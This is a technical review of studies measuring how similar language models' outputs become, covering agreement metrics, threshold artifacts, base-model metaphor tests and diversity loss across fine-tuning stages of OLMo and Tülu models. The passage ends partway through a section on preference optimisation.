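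SoylentNews reports a similar result from Emily Wenger and Yoed Kenett, who gave commercial models and people three standard creativity tests and found the models' answers much more alike. These studies cover finished models, but human answers would also be a convenient baseline for checkpoints, because the same set can be used throughout a training run. An early checkpoint may still fall below the human level of similarity merely because its responses are muddled.

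### Rising accuracy as a confound

When a study of pretraining measures agreement on multiple-choice questions, correct answers alone make models agree, and the size of this effect can be calculated. Suppose each question has four options and two models have the same accuracy a. If they err independently and spread their errors evenly over the three wrong options, they agree with probability

a² + (1 − a)² / 3.

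Two equally accurate models that answer four-option questions independently, with errors spread evenly over the wrong options, would agree on 28% of questions at 40% accuracy and 81% at 90% accuracy. Agreement would nearly triple during training even though the models shared nothing except correct answers.

Cohen's κ, which van der Wal and colleagues used for the PolyPythias models, doesn't solve this. If the correct answers are spread evenly over the four positions, κ subtracts 25% for chance agreement at any accuracy, so its value for the two independent models still rises from 0.04 to 0.75 as their accuracy increases.

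Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, subtract the agreement that accuracy alone would produce. Their measure, chance adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), is

κₚ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp).

Here c_obs is the probability that two models give the same answer when each samples from its own probabilities, averaged over the questions. c_exp is the agreement expected from two independent models that give the correct option the same average probability as the real ones and divide the rest evenly among the wrong options. With four options, this is the formula above with a replaced by the average probability of the correct option. If observed agreement rises from 42% at 40% accuracy to 85% at 90% accuracy, raw agreement doubles, but CAPA, which measures similarity beyond accuracy, hardly changes, going from about 0.19 to about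 0.20.

CAPA has two weaknesses that matter for checkpoints. The first is that it treats all questions as equally hard. Suppose two models know the answers to the same half of a set of four-option questions and guess at random on the rest. Their accuracy and their agreement are both 62.5%, which gives a CAPA of 0.33, although their guesses are independent.

CAPA also depends on how confident the models are. If an untrained model gives each of four options a probability of 25%, both c_obs and c_exp are 0.25, so the model has a CAPA of 0 with a copy of itself. A fully confident model would have a CAPA of 1 with its copy. The measure can therefore rise during training just because the models become more confident. Plotting each model's CAPA with its own copy at every checkpoint would show how much agreement was possible at that level of confidence.

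*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) takes a simpler approach and looks only at questions that both models get wrong. Among 71 models on the HELM leaderboard, two models chose the same wrong answer an average of 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked a wrong option at random. Among 349 models on a HuggingFace leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the figures were 42% and 13%. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on 99.87% of the questions they both got wrong, though the researchers knew of no public link between them.

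Random guessing among the wrong options is also an easy baseline to exceed, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If one wrong option attracts 70% of the errors on each question and the other two attract 15% each, two independent models that both err will choose the same wrong answer 53.5% of the time. Much of the excess agreement on HELM could therefore come from tempting wrong options. Human errors on the same questions would be a better baseline.

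Both studies find that more accurate models make more similar mistakes. Goel and colleagues divided 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group from other developers. CAPA rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, and the trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. In Kim, Garg and colleagues' regression for HELM, the expected agreement on errors is 0.60 for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and 0.74 if both are one standard deviation above average.

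These results fit the idea that models converge as they improve, but they come from finished models, and the more accurate ones may also be newer or share more training data. As accuracy rises, the questions that models still get wrong are mostly hard ones, some of which may have an especially tempting wrong option or a mistake in the answer key. Goel and colleagues found only slightly more similarity on harder questions, which suggests that difficulty is not the main cause of their trend. In a training run, a researcher can remove the effect of changing questions by using only those that both models get wrong at every checkpoint.

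### How a threshold makes gradual change look sudden

Many results on convergence count the pairs or prompts above a threshold, as Jiang and colleagues do with 0.8. Such counts are easy to understand, but they distort the timing of a change. Suppose the similarities between two models' responses follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.08, and the mean rises at a constant rate during training:

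| Mean similarity | Share above 0.7 | Share above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.6% | Under 0.01% |
| 0.60 | 10.6% | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 50.0% | 10.6% |
| 0.80 | 89.4% | 50.0% |

With a threshold of 0.8, the share barely changes while the mean rises from 0.50 to 0.60, but it jumps from about 11% to 50% as the mean rises from 0.70 to 0.80. A researcher who plotted only the share might look for a cause in the data from that part of the run, although the mean was rising no faster there. With a threshold of 0.7, the same jump appears one row earlier.

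A change in spread can have a similar effect, even if the average pair is no more alike than before. If the mean stays at 0.70 but the standard deviation grows from 0.08 to 0.12, the share of pairs above 0.8 rises from about 11% to 20%.

Plotting the mean avoids both problems, though it can hide a change confined to a few prompts. Plotting the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles as well would reveal such a change. A real jump should also appear in a measure without a threshold.

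### Dating the onset

To date the onset, researchers choose a continuous measure of similarity and a baseline before looking at the curve. For each prompt and checkpoint, they subtract the baseline from the similarity between models, then average this excess over prompts. They then estimate how much the average would change with different prompts and models.

To estimate the sampling error, the researcher resamples the prompts and the models, drawing as many of each as in the original sets and allowing repeats, then recalculates the whole curve, including the baseline. The spread of the curves after a few thousand repetitions gives the estimate. Each repetition should use the same prompts and models at every checkpoint, as Qiu and colleagues do with prompts across model years, so that differences between samples don't look like changes over time. If a model is drawn twice, the researcher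 has to leave out its pairing with itself, because that would measure how much the model repeats itself.

It would be a mistake to resample pairs of models, because pairs that share a model aren't independent. Ten models form 45 pairs, and each model is in nine of them. Suppose each model raises or lowers the similarity of all its pairs by an amount with standard deviation σ_m, and each pair varies further with standard deviation σ_p. With n models, the variance of the average is

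4σ_m² / n + 2σ_p² / (n(n − 1)).

If σ_m is 0.03 and σ_p is 0.02, the standard error for ten models is about 0.019. Treating the 45 pairs as independent gives 0.007, which could make a chance difference look like a clear onset. Closely related models should enter or leave a sample together. For example, two of Meta's Llama models agreed on 97% of their shared errors on HELM. One was built on a text-only relative of the other. With only two training runs, resampling models isn't useful, and the result applies only to those runs.

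The rule for dating the onset also needs a minimum excess. If the rule only tests whether the excess is above zero, a study with more prompts will date the onset earlier because it can detect a smaller excess. Suppose the excess grows by 0.01 every 10,000 steps and varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 0.15. Counting only the variation between prompts, a study with 100 prompts can detect an excess of about 0.03, at step 30,000, and one with 900 prompts can detect about 0.01, at step 10,000. The two studies would report different onsets for the same run unless both used the same minimum excess, set in advance.

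Testing many checkpoints also produces false alarms. If there were no real excess, a test with a 2.5% error rate at each of 50 independent checkpoints would give at least one false onset 72% of the time. Checkpoints from one run are not independent, so the true figure is lower, but still well above 2.5%. Widening the error band until 95% of the resampled curves stay inside it at every checkpoint corrects for this.

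The edges of that band then give an interval for the onset. Here is an invented run in which the researcher has decided that an excess below 0.02 is too small to matter:

| Tokens (billions) | Excess over baseline | 95% band for the whole curve |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.004 | −0.011 to 0.019 |
| 200 | 0.012 | −0.003 to 0.027 |
| 300 | 0.021 | 0.006 to 0.036 |
| 400 | 0.033 | 0.018 to 0.048 |
| 500 | 0.041 | 0.026 to 0.056 |

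The estimated excess first passes 0.02 between 200 and 300 billion tokens, but the onset could fall anywhere between 100 and 500 billion, because the whole band is below 0.02 at 100 billion and above it from 500 billion onwards. More prompts and models would narrow the band, but even with no sampling error, the onset interval could not be shorter than the gap between two neighbouring checkpoints.

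The rule requires the excess to last, which matters in early pretraining. Fehlauer and colleagues' replicas agreed strongly around step 256 because they all predicted common words, then diverged. If agreement exceeded the minimum at that point, fell below it and later recovered, the rule would date the onset to the recovery. That is the right date for lasting convergence, but the early peak should be reported too, because someone who stopped the analysis at step 256 would have called it the onset.

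"Lasting" can only mean lasting until the last checkpoint tested. An excess that first appears at that checkpoint might disappear in the next thousand steps, so the rule should require at least one or two later checkpoints to confirm it.

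## Testing models before fine-tuning

A base model may continue the text of a request for a metaphor instead of answering it. So if models' responses first become similar after SFT, SFT may have changed which metaphors the models favour, or the models may have already favoured the same metaphors but only started answering the request after SFT.

Irrelevant continuations and other broken output also make base models look more varied than they are. Karouzos and colleagues found that on some tasks nearly all the variety that fine-tuning removed consisted of errors, though on others most of the loss was among correct answers. Base models are also sometimes less varied than the people they imitate. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), three of four base models typically gave matching answers to survey questions 1.6 to 2.9 times as often as the survey data would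 predict.

### Three ways to ask for a metaphor

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, get around the problem by starting the answer themselves. They tested the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Olmo 3 7B and Qwen3 8B on five topics, using three formats. Each format ends with the topic and the word "is", so the model only has to finish the sentence:

- **Plain completion:** "Here is a metaphor about time: time is".
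- **Three examples:** a list of metaphors that compares life to a journey, love to a battlefield and anger to a fire, followed by "time is".
- **Assistant opening:** the plain completion with "Sure! Happy to help." in front of it.

Each model produced 100 completions of up to 30 tokens per topic, with the same sampling settings and embedding model that Jiang and colleagues used. In all three models, the assistant opening produced the most similar answers. The three examples produced slightly less similar answers, and plain completion produced the most varied ones, including comparisons of time to a rubber band and a worm. Qwen3's answers became similar with the least prompting.

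The assistant format differs from plain completion by only four words, so comparing the two isolates the effect of the opening well. However, the similarity scores partly reflect grammar. With plain completion, the models often wrote phrases like "the smell of vanilla when you enter the kitchen of a grandmother" for nostalgia. The other two formats mostly produced short sentences with the same structure, such as "a warm blanket on a cold night", and texts with the same structure tend to score as more similar even if their ideas differ. The software that identified what each metaphor compared its topic to also relied on that structure, and often failed on the plain completions. Some of the variation that Fortier and colleagues interpret as diversity is only varied sentence structure.

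Under the assistant opening, each model had a clear favourite for most topics:

| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | Olmo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | River, 87% | Thief, 85% | Thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | Time machine, 30% | Blanket, 31% | Ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | Shadow, 51% | Shadow, 30% | Shadow, 37% |
| Language | Bridge, 21% | Bridge, 56% | Bridge, 43% |
| Hope | Light, 33% | Candle, 29% | Lighthouse, 34% |

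### Do the base models agree with each other?

Fortier and colleagues conclude that homogeneity is already present before fine-tuning. But their similarity scores compare answers from the same model, so they measure repetition within each model. Evidence of convergence across models has to come from the favourites in the table, and for time, those favourites are evidence against convergence.

Llama chooses the river 87% of the time and Olmo the thief 85% of the time. They match most often if all of Llama's remaining answers use the thief and all of Olmo's use the river, which gives a probability of

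0.87 × 0.15 + 0.13 × 0.85 ≈ 0.24.

Two answers from Llama match at least 76% of the time, and two from Olmo at least 72%, but an answer from Llama matches one from Olmo at most about 24% of the time. Olmo and Qwen do converge on this topic. Both favour the thief, and their answers match at least 65% of the time.

All three models have the same favourite for doubt and for language, but this is weaker evidence of convergence than it may seem, because the favourite's share is often small and so guarantees few matches. The next table gives the lowest and highest match probabilities consistent with the published shares, assuming no other idea is more common than the favourite.

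| Pair of base models | Time | Doubt | Language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 and Olmo 3 | 0–24% | 15–30% | 12–21% |
| Llama 3.1 and Qwen3 | 0–31% | 19–37% | 9–21% |
| Olmo 3 and Qwen3 | 65–68% | 11–30% | 24–43% |

Llama and Olmo share the same most common response for "language", which is "bridge", but their responses can match in at most 21% of cases, a lower maximum than for "time". Comparing only the most common responses is therefore a poor substitute for comparing the full distributions.

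Comparing only the models' most common responses can also hide similarities. These responses differ across the three models for nostalgia, but each model also produced time machines, warm blankets and ghosts, so they share ideas but produce them at different rates. For hope, the most common responses are a light, a candle and a lighthouse. Fortier and colleagues place these in one field of meaning, and a coder who labelled all three as a source of light would find that the responses of each pair of models match at least 10% of the time.

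Two models have the same favourite in seven of 15 cases, counting each pair of models on each topic as one case. This would be surprising if each model picked its favourite at random from dozens of ideas, but it may not be for conventional metaphors. Nobody has asked people to complete the same sentences for comparison.

*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) provides broader evidence of agreement. Parikh asked 105 finished models for one-word answers in 96 categories, such as a tree or a tool. For each category, Parikh took the finished models' most common answers, about six of them, and measured how much probability several base models gave to each, which didn't require the base models to write anything. Every base model ranked the finished models' top answer first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. For Olmo 3.1 32B, the figure was 68% both before and after SFT.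 When that base model wrote its own answers, only 23% matched the top answer, so sampled text greatly understated a preference the model already had.

This is a better test of cross-model convergence than the metaphors, because it compares base models with a large group of other models. One weakness is that a base model's most likely answer may not be among the six candidates, and the candidate it ranks first may still have a low probability. Another is that the format changed from a plain question and answer for base models to a chat turn for fine-tuned ones. A preference for common words probably doesn't explain the result, because the finished models' top answer was the most common word among all their answers in only 14 of the 96 categories.

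### How much comes from the prompt?

Fortier and colleagues chose their three example metaphors because they are well known, and a list of clichés invites another cliché. Their own follow-up experiments show how strong this effect is. When they used nature-themed examples (a tide, a storm and a drought), the answers shifted towards seeds, clouds, mist and fog. They also varied how conventional the examples were and counted the resulting metaphors for time:

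| Examples in the prompt | River | Thief | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common (rollercoaster, drug, storm) | 82% | 17% | 1% |
| Mixed (journey, garden, microwave) | 64% | 15% | 21% |
| Less common (library, garden, kettle) | 27% | 2% | 71% |

With common examples, two answers match about 70% of the time. With less common ones, they match less than 19% of the time, because the other answers are spread over 26 ideas, none with more than a 16% share. Fortier and colleagues reply that a base model may hold several strong associations, and that different prompts bring out different ones. They also note that none of the examples' own images became a dominant answer, so the models weren't simply copying. But if different prompts bring out different associations, a base model has no single level of repetition for fine-tuning to reveal.

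In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) found the same dependence on the prompt in a different task. They asked models for random numbers using 100 different openings, from "drum roll... your lucky number is:" to "According to my calculations, the number is". For the base models, OLMo 2 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, the distribution of numbers varied greatly with the opening. After SFT, the opening had little effect on the distribution.

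Samanta and colleagues then looked for the opening that made the base model most like the SFT model. They found a close match for most of the number tasks, consistent with the idea that SFT selects a distribution the base model already had. None of the 100 openings produced such a match for one-word metaphors involving time, so the search did not support this idea for the kind of task that Fortier and colleagues studied. Searching 100 openings also makes a good match by chance more likely, so researchers should choose their formats before they look at the fine-tuned model's answers.

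Another problem is that a base model could have picked up its favourite responses from chatbots, through chat transcripts in web crawls or instruction data like that in Olmo 3's midtraining mix. Fortier and colleagues suggest that Qwen3 needs less prompting because its pretraining included more text of this kind, but they didn't examine any pretraining data.

The most direct check would be to give the same unfinished sentences to a model trained on older text, such as the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. If it also completes "time is" with a river or a thief, chatbot text isn't needed to explain the preference. More varied answers would be harder to interpret, because Pythia also differs in size and training.

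The assistant opening makes this problem worse because chatbots, unlike most people, begin metaphors with "Sure! Happy to help." A base model that continues such a line may be predicting what a chatbot would write next, and three base models could then agree because they all imitate the same assistants. Fortier and colleagues chose the opening because it calls up an assistant persona. They claim that the preference exists before fine-tuning, which could be true even if the models learned it from chatbot text. In that case, though, the preference would come from the output of earlier models rather than from shared human writing.

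The format with three examples partly addresses this objection, because it contains no assistant-style text and produces almost as much repetition. Its example metaphors could steer the answers, but the assistant opening contains none. It is reassuring that both formats make the answers more alike despite their different weaknesses. But neither can rule out the influence of chatbot text in the pretraining data.

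Some favourites also change after fine-tuning. Fortier and colleagues gave Llama a light round of SFT that taught it the form of a metaphor without using any of the five topics. The river remained the favourite for time and the shadow for doubt, but the favourites for nostalgia, language and hope became a photograph, a map and a compass. A base model's favourite is therefore not enough to predict what the fine-tuned model will say.

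Olmo may have changed in a way that matters more for convergence. Its base model favoured the metaphor of time as a thief, but the sample answers that Fortier and colleagues print from its SFT, DPO and final versions all use the river. This is only a hint, because there is one answer per version and the prompt was different. If the shift is real, fine-tuning moved Olmo from the thief towards the river, which Llama also favours. The two models would then have come to agree more during fine-tuning, even though both were already repetitive before it.

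### Using the same format before and after fine-tuning

Most comparisons give the base model plain text and the fine-tuned model a chat template, the special tokens and role labels that mark turns in a conversation. This changes the weights and the format at once. A third measurement, of the fine-tuned model on plain text, separates the two effects. If D is the average distance between responses,

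D(base, plain) − D(SFT, chat) = [D(base, plain) − D(SFT, plain)] + [D(SFT, plain) − D(SFT, chat)].

The first bracket is the effect of the new weights and the second is the effect of the template.

The chat template's effect can be large. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five fine-tuned models on nine tasks, once with the full chat template and once with just the instruction. Responses were more varied without the template in 41 of 45 comparisons. For example, when the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B continued short stories from one dataset, the average distance between its responses was 0.392 with the template and 0.555 without it. Suppose the base model had scored 0.65 on plain text. The usual comparison would show a drop of 0.258, which researchers would attribute entirely to SFT, although 0.163 of it, or 63%, came from the template.

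When Yun and colleagues replaced the special tokens with the plain-text role labels "user" and "assistant", responses were still less varied than with the instruction alone. This matters because people often use a question-and-answer layout to get answers from a base model.

Removing the template can make a fine-tuned model less accurate, because the model was trained on that format. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Llama model with a template, and its accuracy on the GSM8K mathematics problems fell from 39% to 24% when they removed the template at test time. Some of the extra variety may therefore come from worse answers.

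They also trained a version that never used a template. On one short-story task, the average distance between its responses was 0.398, compared with 0.365 for the first model with its template and 0.474 for the first model without it. On that task, most of the variety gained by removing the template seems to come from testing the model without the template it was trained with. On four other tasks, the version trained without a template was about as varied as the first model without its template, or more so, which suggests that the template itself narrows the answers. All these figures measure repetition within a single model, and it is still unknown whether removing the template also makes different models less alike.

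Models should be tested in several shared formats, since the results depend heavily on the wording. The formats should differ in more than punctuation or spacing. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), rewording open-ended survey questions raised the entropy of four fine-tuned models' answers by an average of 0.98 nats, which multiplies the effective number of answers by about 2.7. Superficial changes to the same prompt raised entropy by only 0.01 nats.

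A reasonable design would be to test every checkpoint with plain completion, several sets of examples with different themes, and an assistant opening, and to report the results for each format separately. If the similarity between two models rises at SFT in every format, the likely cause is a change in the weights. If it rises only when the fine-tuned models use their chat templates, the likely cause is the template.

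### Testing checkpoints from within pretraining

Testing a finished base model can show that a preference existed before SFT, but not when it formed. No published study seems to have compared different models' written answers at intermediate pretraining checkpoints. Fehlauer and colleagues come closest, but they compared next-token probabilities in small replicas.

Checkpoints for a study of unfinished metaphors are available. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) samples about 20 checkpoints per model from the first trillion training tokens of OLMo 2, Olmo 3, Pythia, and LLM360's Amber and Crystal. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) uses 17 checkpoints of Olmo 3 7B, from 4.2 billion to 6.1 trillion tokens, mostly from early in the run. Either schedule would work for this study.

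However, early checkpoints may not use a prompt in the same way as later ones. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) tracked the ability to learn from examples in OLMo 2. At the first checkpoint tested, after 42 billion tokens, the 7-billion-parameter model could already copy a label repeated in its prompt. It could not infer a label from an item's category until about 630 billion tokens, and the 1-billion-parameter model never could. An early checkpoint given three example metaphors might therefore repeat the journey or the battlefield. Two models would then look alike because they had copied the same prompt, so any answer that reuses an example should be counted separately.

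Plain completion is the safest format for the earliest checkpoints because it requires the least of the model, though many of the answers will be unusable. Parikh's method of comparing the probabilities of fixed candidates avoids that problem. A researcher could track each model's preferences among "river", "thief" and a few dozen other candidates long before it writes good metaphors. The candidates should include unusual ideas as well as the finished models' most common answers, or the test will miss preferences that later disappear.

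A model's internal state can contain information that its output doesn't yet reflect, so varied answers at an early checkpoint don't prove that a preference is absent. Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026), in *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, gave Pythia 1.4B lists that paired names with tasks and asked for the task that belonged to one name. They also trained a separate classifier to find the right task from the model's internal state. At the final checkpoint, the classifier was correct on 225 of the 272 questions that the model got wrong, compared with 75 of 330 at step 1,000. This is a reason to record probabilities as well as written answers, although it doesn't show that the model could use the information, and the task didn't involve metaphors.

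Intermediate checkpoints could also help settle the objection about chatbot text. Olmo 3's midtraining mix contains far more instruction data than its earlier pretraining. If the assistant opening works by evoking a chatbot persona that the model learned from such data, the gap in similarity between that format and plain completion should widen during midtraining. If the gap is just as wide before midtraining as after it, the added instruction data can't be responsible, although chat transcripts in the web crawl still could be.

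## Following convergence through the stages of fine-tuning

All four studies in this section use Ai2's OLMo and Tülu models, whose weights from every fine-tuning stage are public. Only Qiu and colleagues measure cross-model convergence directly, by comparing two different models. The other three studies measure how much a single model repeats itself, which is relevant because it limits how often two models can agree.

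### Repetition after SFT

Fortier and colleagues gave Jiang and colleagues' 100 open-ended prompts to four models, two from the Instruct line of Olmo 3 and two from Tülu 3. They sampled 50 responses per prompt after each stage and averaged the cosine between responses from the same model:

| Model | After SFT | After DPO | After RLVR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
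| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

They conclude that responses are already very similar after SFT and that the later stages add only a little. This describes Olmo 3 better than Tülu 3, whose similarity scores rose by 0.09 to 0.10 at DPO, about three times the rise for Olmo 3. Tülu 3's scores after SFT were also close to the median of 0.70 to 0.72 that Schaeffer and colleagues found for responses that gave different ideas for the same prompt. The comparison is rough because that baseline comes from other models, but it suggests that much of Tülu 3's similarity after SFT came from answering the same question rather than repeating the same idea.

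Preference training may have contributed to a model's repetition even if repetition is already high after SFT. Developers often take SFT answers from finished models such as GPT-4, which had already been through preference training, and SFT may pass on the effects of that training to the new model.

Largely the same prompts produced the most repetitive responses at each stage. Fortier and colleagues ranked the 100 prompts by response similarity after each stage and found rank correlations of 0.870 to 0.994 between consecutive stages. They infer that DPO and RLVR raise the overall level of repetition without changing which prompts produce it. Part of this stability probably comes from the prompts themselves, since a request for a sentence ending in "apple" allows less variety than a request for a story. The ranking also doesn't measure whether a model keeps the same ideas, because a model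 could switch to different ideas and repeat them just as often.

All four models answered the same prompts, so their responses could also show whether the models grew more alike, but Fortier and colleagues report only averages within each model. The few answers they print are suggestive at best. For the time prompt, they give one answer per model and stage, and all twelve use the river. Asked for three instrumental pieces to suit a rainy night, no two models name the same piece after SFT or after DPO. After RLVR, two models name Satie's "Gymnopédie No. 1" and two name Debussy's "Clair de Lune", but with only one answer from each model, that could easily be chance.

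### Three versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues also studied one model at a time, but included the base model. They sampled 16 responses per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, code, mathematics, stories and contested questions. Their main measure is the average embedding distance between a model's responses. The table gives the change at each stage as a percentage of the base model's distance, averaged over the tasks.

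| Version of Olmo 3 7B | SFT | DPO | RL | Remaining at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | – | – | −7 | 93% |

Karouzos and colleagues describe Think as collapsing at SFT and Instruct as collapsing at DPO. The table is consistent with this description of Instruct, even though Instruct is 38 points below the base model after SFT and DPO removes only 23 more, because Instruct's SFT started from the Think SFT weights. Its variety therefore fell from 100 in the base model to 38 after Think SFT, rose to 62 after Instruct SFT, then fell to 39 after DPO and finally 34. The Instruct data restored 24 points, and DPO removed 23.

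The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table follows the same path for five of them, again as a percentage of the base model's distance:

| Task | Think SFT | Instruct SFT | Instruct DPO | Final Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 44 | 51 | 42 | 37 |
| Contested questions | 25 | 35 | 24 | 22 |
| General instructions | 44 | 53 | 38 | 35 |
| News summaries | 30 | 80 | 27 | 26 |
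| Questions about common misconceptions | 34 | 93 | 45 | 33 |

DPO had its largest effects on summaries and factual questions, where the Instruct data had restored most of the variety. For stories and contested questions, which are closer to the prompts in *Artificial Hivemind*, most of the loss in variety came in the first round of SFT, and variety changed much less during later SFT and DPO.

The final Think and Instruct models have almost the same average distance, 0.12 and 0.11, compared with 0.32 for the base model. This similarity, which Karouzos and colleagues call convergence, shows only that the two models ended up about equally repetitive, and they could be repeating different answers from each other.

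RL-Zero kept 93% of the base model's variety in stories, but its training may not have changed the model's ability to write them. Nothing in that training rewarded good stories, and a judging model chose RL-Zero's stories over the base model's only about half the time. On general instructions, three of the six RL-Zero models lost about half their variety, so skipping SFT and DPO doesn't always preserve it.

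The per-task results also qualify the finding that variety doesn't return when Think models answer without written reasoning. For news summaries, the final Think model's average distance rose from 0.091 to 0.220 without the reasoning, most of the way back to the base model's 0.279. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the extra variety may come from poor summaries. For stories, where quality barely changed, the distance rose only from 0.199 to 0.245.

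### Lost errors and lost variety

A model that stops making mistakes also becomes less varied, because wrong answers differ from correct ones and from each other. Karouzos and colleagues separate this effect from convergence among correct answers, using six tasks whose answers a program can check. They calculate the average distance between responses twice, once over all 16 and once over only the correct ones. If the first average falls by 0.10 during fine-tuning and the second by 0.06, 60% of the loss comes from correct answers becoming more alike, and the rest comes from errors disappearing.

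| Task | Share of the loss that remains among correct answers |
|---|---|
| Following format instructions (IFEval) | 83% |
| Mathematics (three sets) | 57% to 64% |
| Short Python programs (MBPP) | 38% |
| Python functions (HumanEval) | Under 10% |

The narrowing among correct answers makes it less useful to sample a model repeatedly. On GSM8K, the base model is right in 56% of its attempts and the Think model in 93%. Taking the most common of 16 answers raises the base model's accuracy by 24 points and the Think model's by only 0.4. The Think model had less room to improve, but its attempts were also so alike that extra ones added little information.

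This separation isn't possible for a metaphor or a story, because there is no set of correct answers. On contested questions, Karouzos and colleagues instead used a classifier that judges whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. The Think model's answers had lost 78% of their embedding distance but on balance still contradicted one another, while the Instruct model's answers no longer did. The researchers can't tell whether the Think model still gives a range of opinions or is just inconsistent.

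### Conditional surprise in OLMo 2

Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, measure repetition without an embedding model. They put several responses to one prompt in a row and use a separate base model, Qwen2.5-3B, to calculate the surprisal of the last one. If the earlier responses make the last one easy to predict, the set is repetitive. For n responses r₁ to rₙ, the conditional surprise is

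aₙ = −log₂ p(rₙ | prompt, r₁, …, rₙ₋₁) / (number of bytes in rₙ).

Random characters would score high on this measure, so the researchers multiply it by a coherence term,

C = 2^(−h),

where h is the average surprisal per byte of each response on its own. Gibberish has a high h and therefore a low C. The final score is C × aₙ, averaged over different orders of the responses.

They applied this to ten responses per prompt from OLMo 2 7B, after cutting the responses for each prompt to the same length at every stage:

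| Stage | General instructions (150 prompts) | Prompts chosen to test variety (39 prompts) |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.481 | 0.481 |
| SFT | 0.329 | 0.369 |
| DPO | 0.286 | 0.312 |
| RLVR | 0.281 | 0.303 |

The score drops most at SFT, less at DPO and hardly at all at RLVR. This result comes from a different model, OLMo 2, and a different method, so it usefully supports the view that much of the loss of variety happens at SFT. But the size of the SFT drop is uncertain, because the base model received plain prompts while the later versions received chat templates, which reduce variety by themselves.

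The score can also fall because responses become easier to predict on their own, even if they don't repeat each other more. Suppose a base model's responses have a surprisal of 1.2 bits per byte on their own and 0.7 when preceded by nine other responses, while a fine-tuned model's have 0.7 and 0.45. The score falls from 0.30 to 0.28, even though the other responses reduce surprisal by 36% for the fine-tuned model, compared with 42% for the base model. Reporting both surprisals at each stage would avoid this ambiguity.

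The method could be extended to two models by calculating how much nine responses from model A reduce the surprisal of a response from model B, and comparing that with the reduction from nine of B's own responses. This would pick up shared phrases and ideas that an embedding might miss. However, on a benchmark of human-written answers, the method's score was less accurate than the best embedding measure at separating varied sets from repetitive ones.

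### Agreement between two models

Qiu and colleagues compared the Instruct version of Olmo 3 7B with Tülu 3 8B at matching stages, using 263 prompts from Infinity-Chat. The average embedding distance between the two models' responses was 0.252 after SFT, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after RLVR, so about 90% of the drop occurred during DPO. The models also got closer as measured by sentence matching, BLEU and ROUGE-L. In the comparison across model generations, by contrast, embeddings and these finer measures gave opposite results.

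The two models finished only slightly closer together than the average pair among the study's 18 finished models, which was 0.176 apart on a similar set of prompts. After SFT they had been further apart than that, even though they come from one developer and share some training data. Their shared SFT data had evidently not made them unusually similar.

Some of the fall at DPO must reflect greater repetition within each model, since Fortier and colleagues found that both families became more repetitive at that stage. A rough calculation suggests that the two models' typical responses probably also moved closer together. The 18 finished models have an average within-model distance of 0.101. If both Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 finished at that level, and the angle between their average vectors never changed, their within-model distance after SFT would have to have been about 0.196, nearly twice as large.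 Fortier and colleagues found that the distance after SFT was only 1.24 times the final one for Olmo 3 7B and 1.52 times for Tülu 3 8B, although the embedding models differ, so these ratios may not carry over exactly.

Some of the presentation diverged even as the content converged. By the end of RLVR, the two models differed more often in whether they used headings, opening pleasantries and closing offers of help. They became more similar in how densely they used lists, while differences in how varied their vocabulary was grew at DPO and then shrank. In the rainy-night example, both Olmo 3 models open with "Absolutely!" after DPO, but neither Tülu 3 model does.

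A growing mismatch in headings doesn't always mean that two models have adopted different habits. If one uses headings in a share x of its responses and the other in a share y, they differ with probability

x(1 − y) + y(1 − x).

If two models each use headings 10% of the time, the mismatch between them, or the chance that only one of their two responses has headings, is 18%. If both use them 50% of the time, the mismatch is 50%, although their habits are still identical. The mismatch between two responses from the same model would rise equally, so comparing the two mismatches shows whether the models' habits have separated.

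Headings and openings diverged, so a shared answer format probably did not cause the convergence at DPO. Qiu and colleagues prompted the base models with three worked examples but used none at later stages, so they treat the base-model results only as a reference. Their study doesn't establish whether SFT brought the two models together or pushed them apart.

### How preference optimisation can sharpen existing leanings

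DPO can make a model more repetitive without teaching it any new ideas. Its ideal solution is the same as that of a method that rewards good answers while keeping the model close to its starting point. Let p(y) be the probability of answer y before the stage, r(y) its reward, and β the strength of the penalty for moving away. The best new distribution π maximises

Σ π(y) r(y) − β KL(π‖p),

and the solution is

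π(y) ∝ p(y) exp(r(y)/β).

Now suppose several answers are equally good, but judges slightly prefer the more typical ones. Their rewards are then a constant plus α log p(y), where α is the strength of that preference, and the solution becomes

π(y) ∝ p(y)^(1 + α/β).

For any positive α the power is above 1, so training shifts probability from less likely answers to more likely ones. If α equals β, training squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 1. For a model choosing among three metaphors, probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 become about 0.66, 0.24 and 0.11, and the chance that two of its responses match rises from 0.38 to 0.50.

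The effect on agreement with another model depends on whether they have the same favourite. The next table squares the probabilities of both models:

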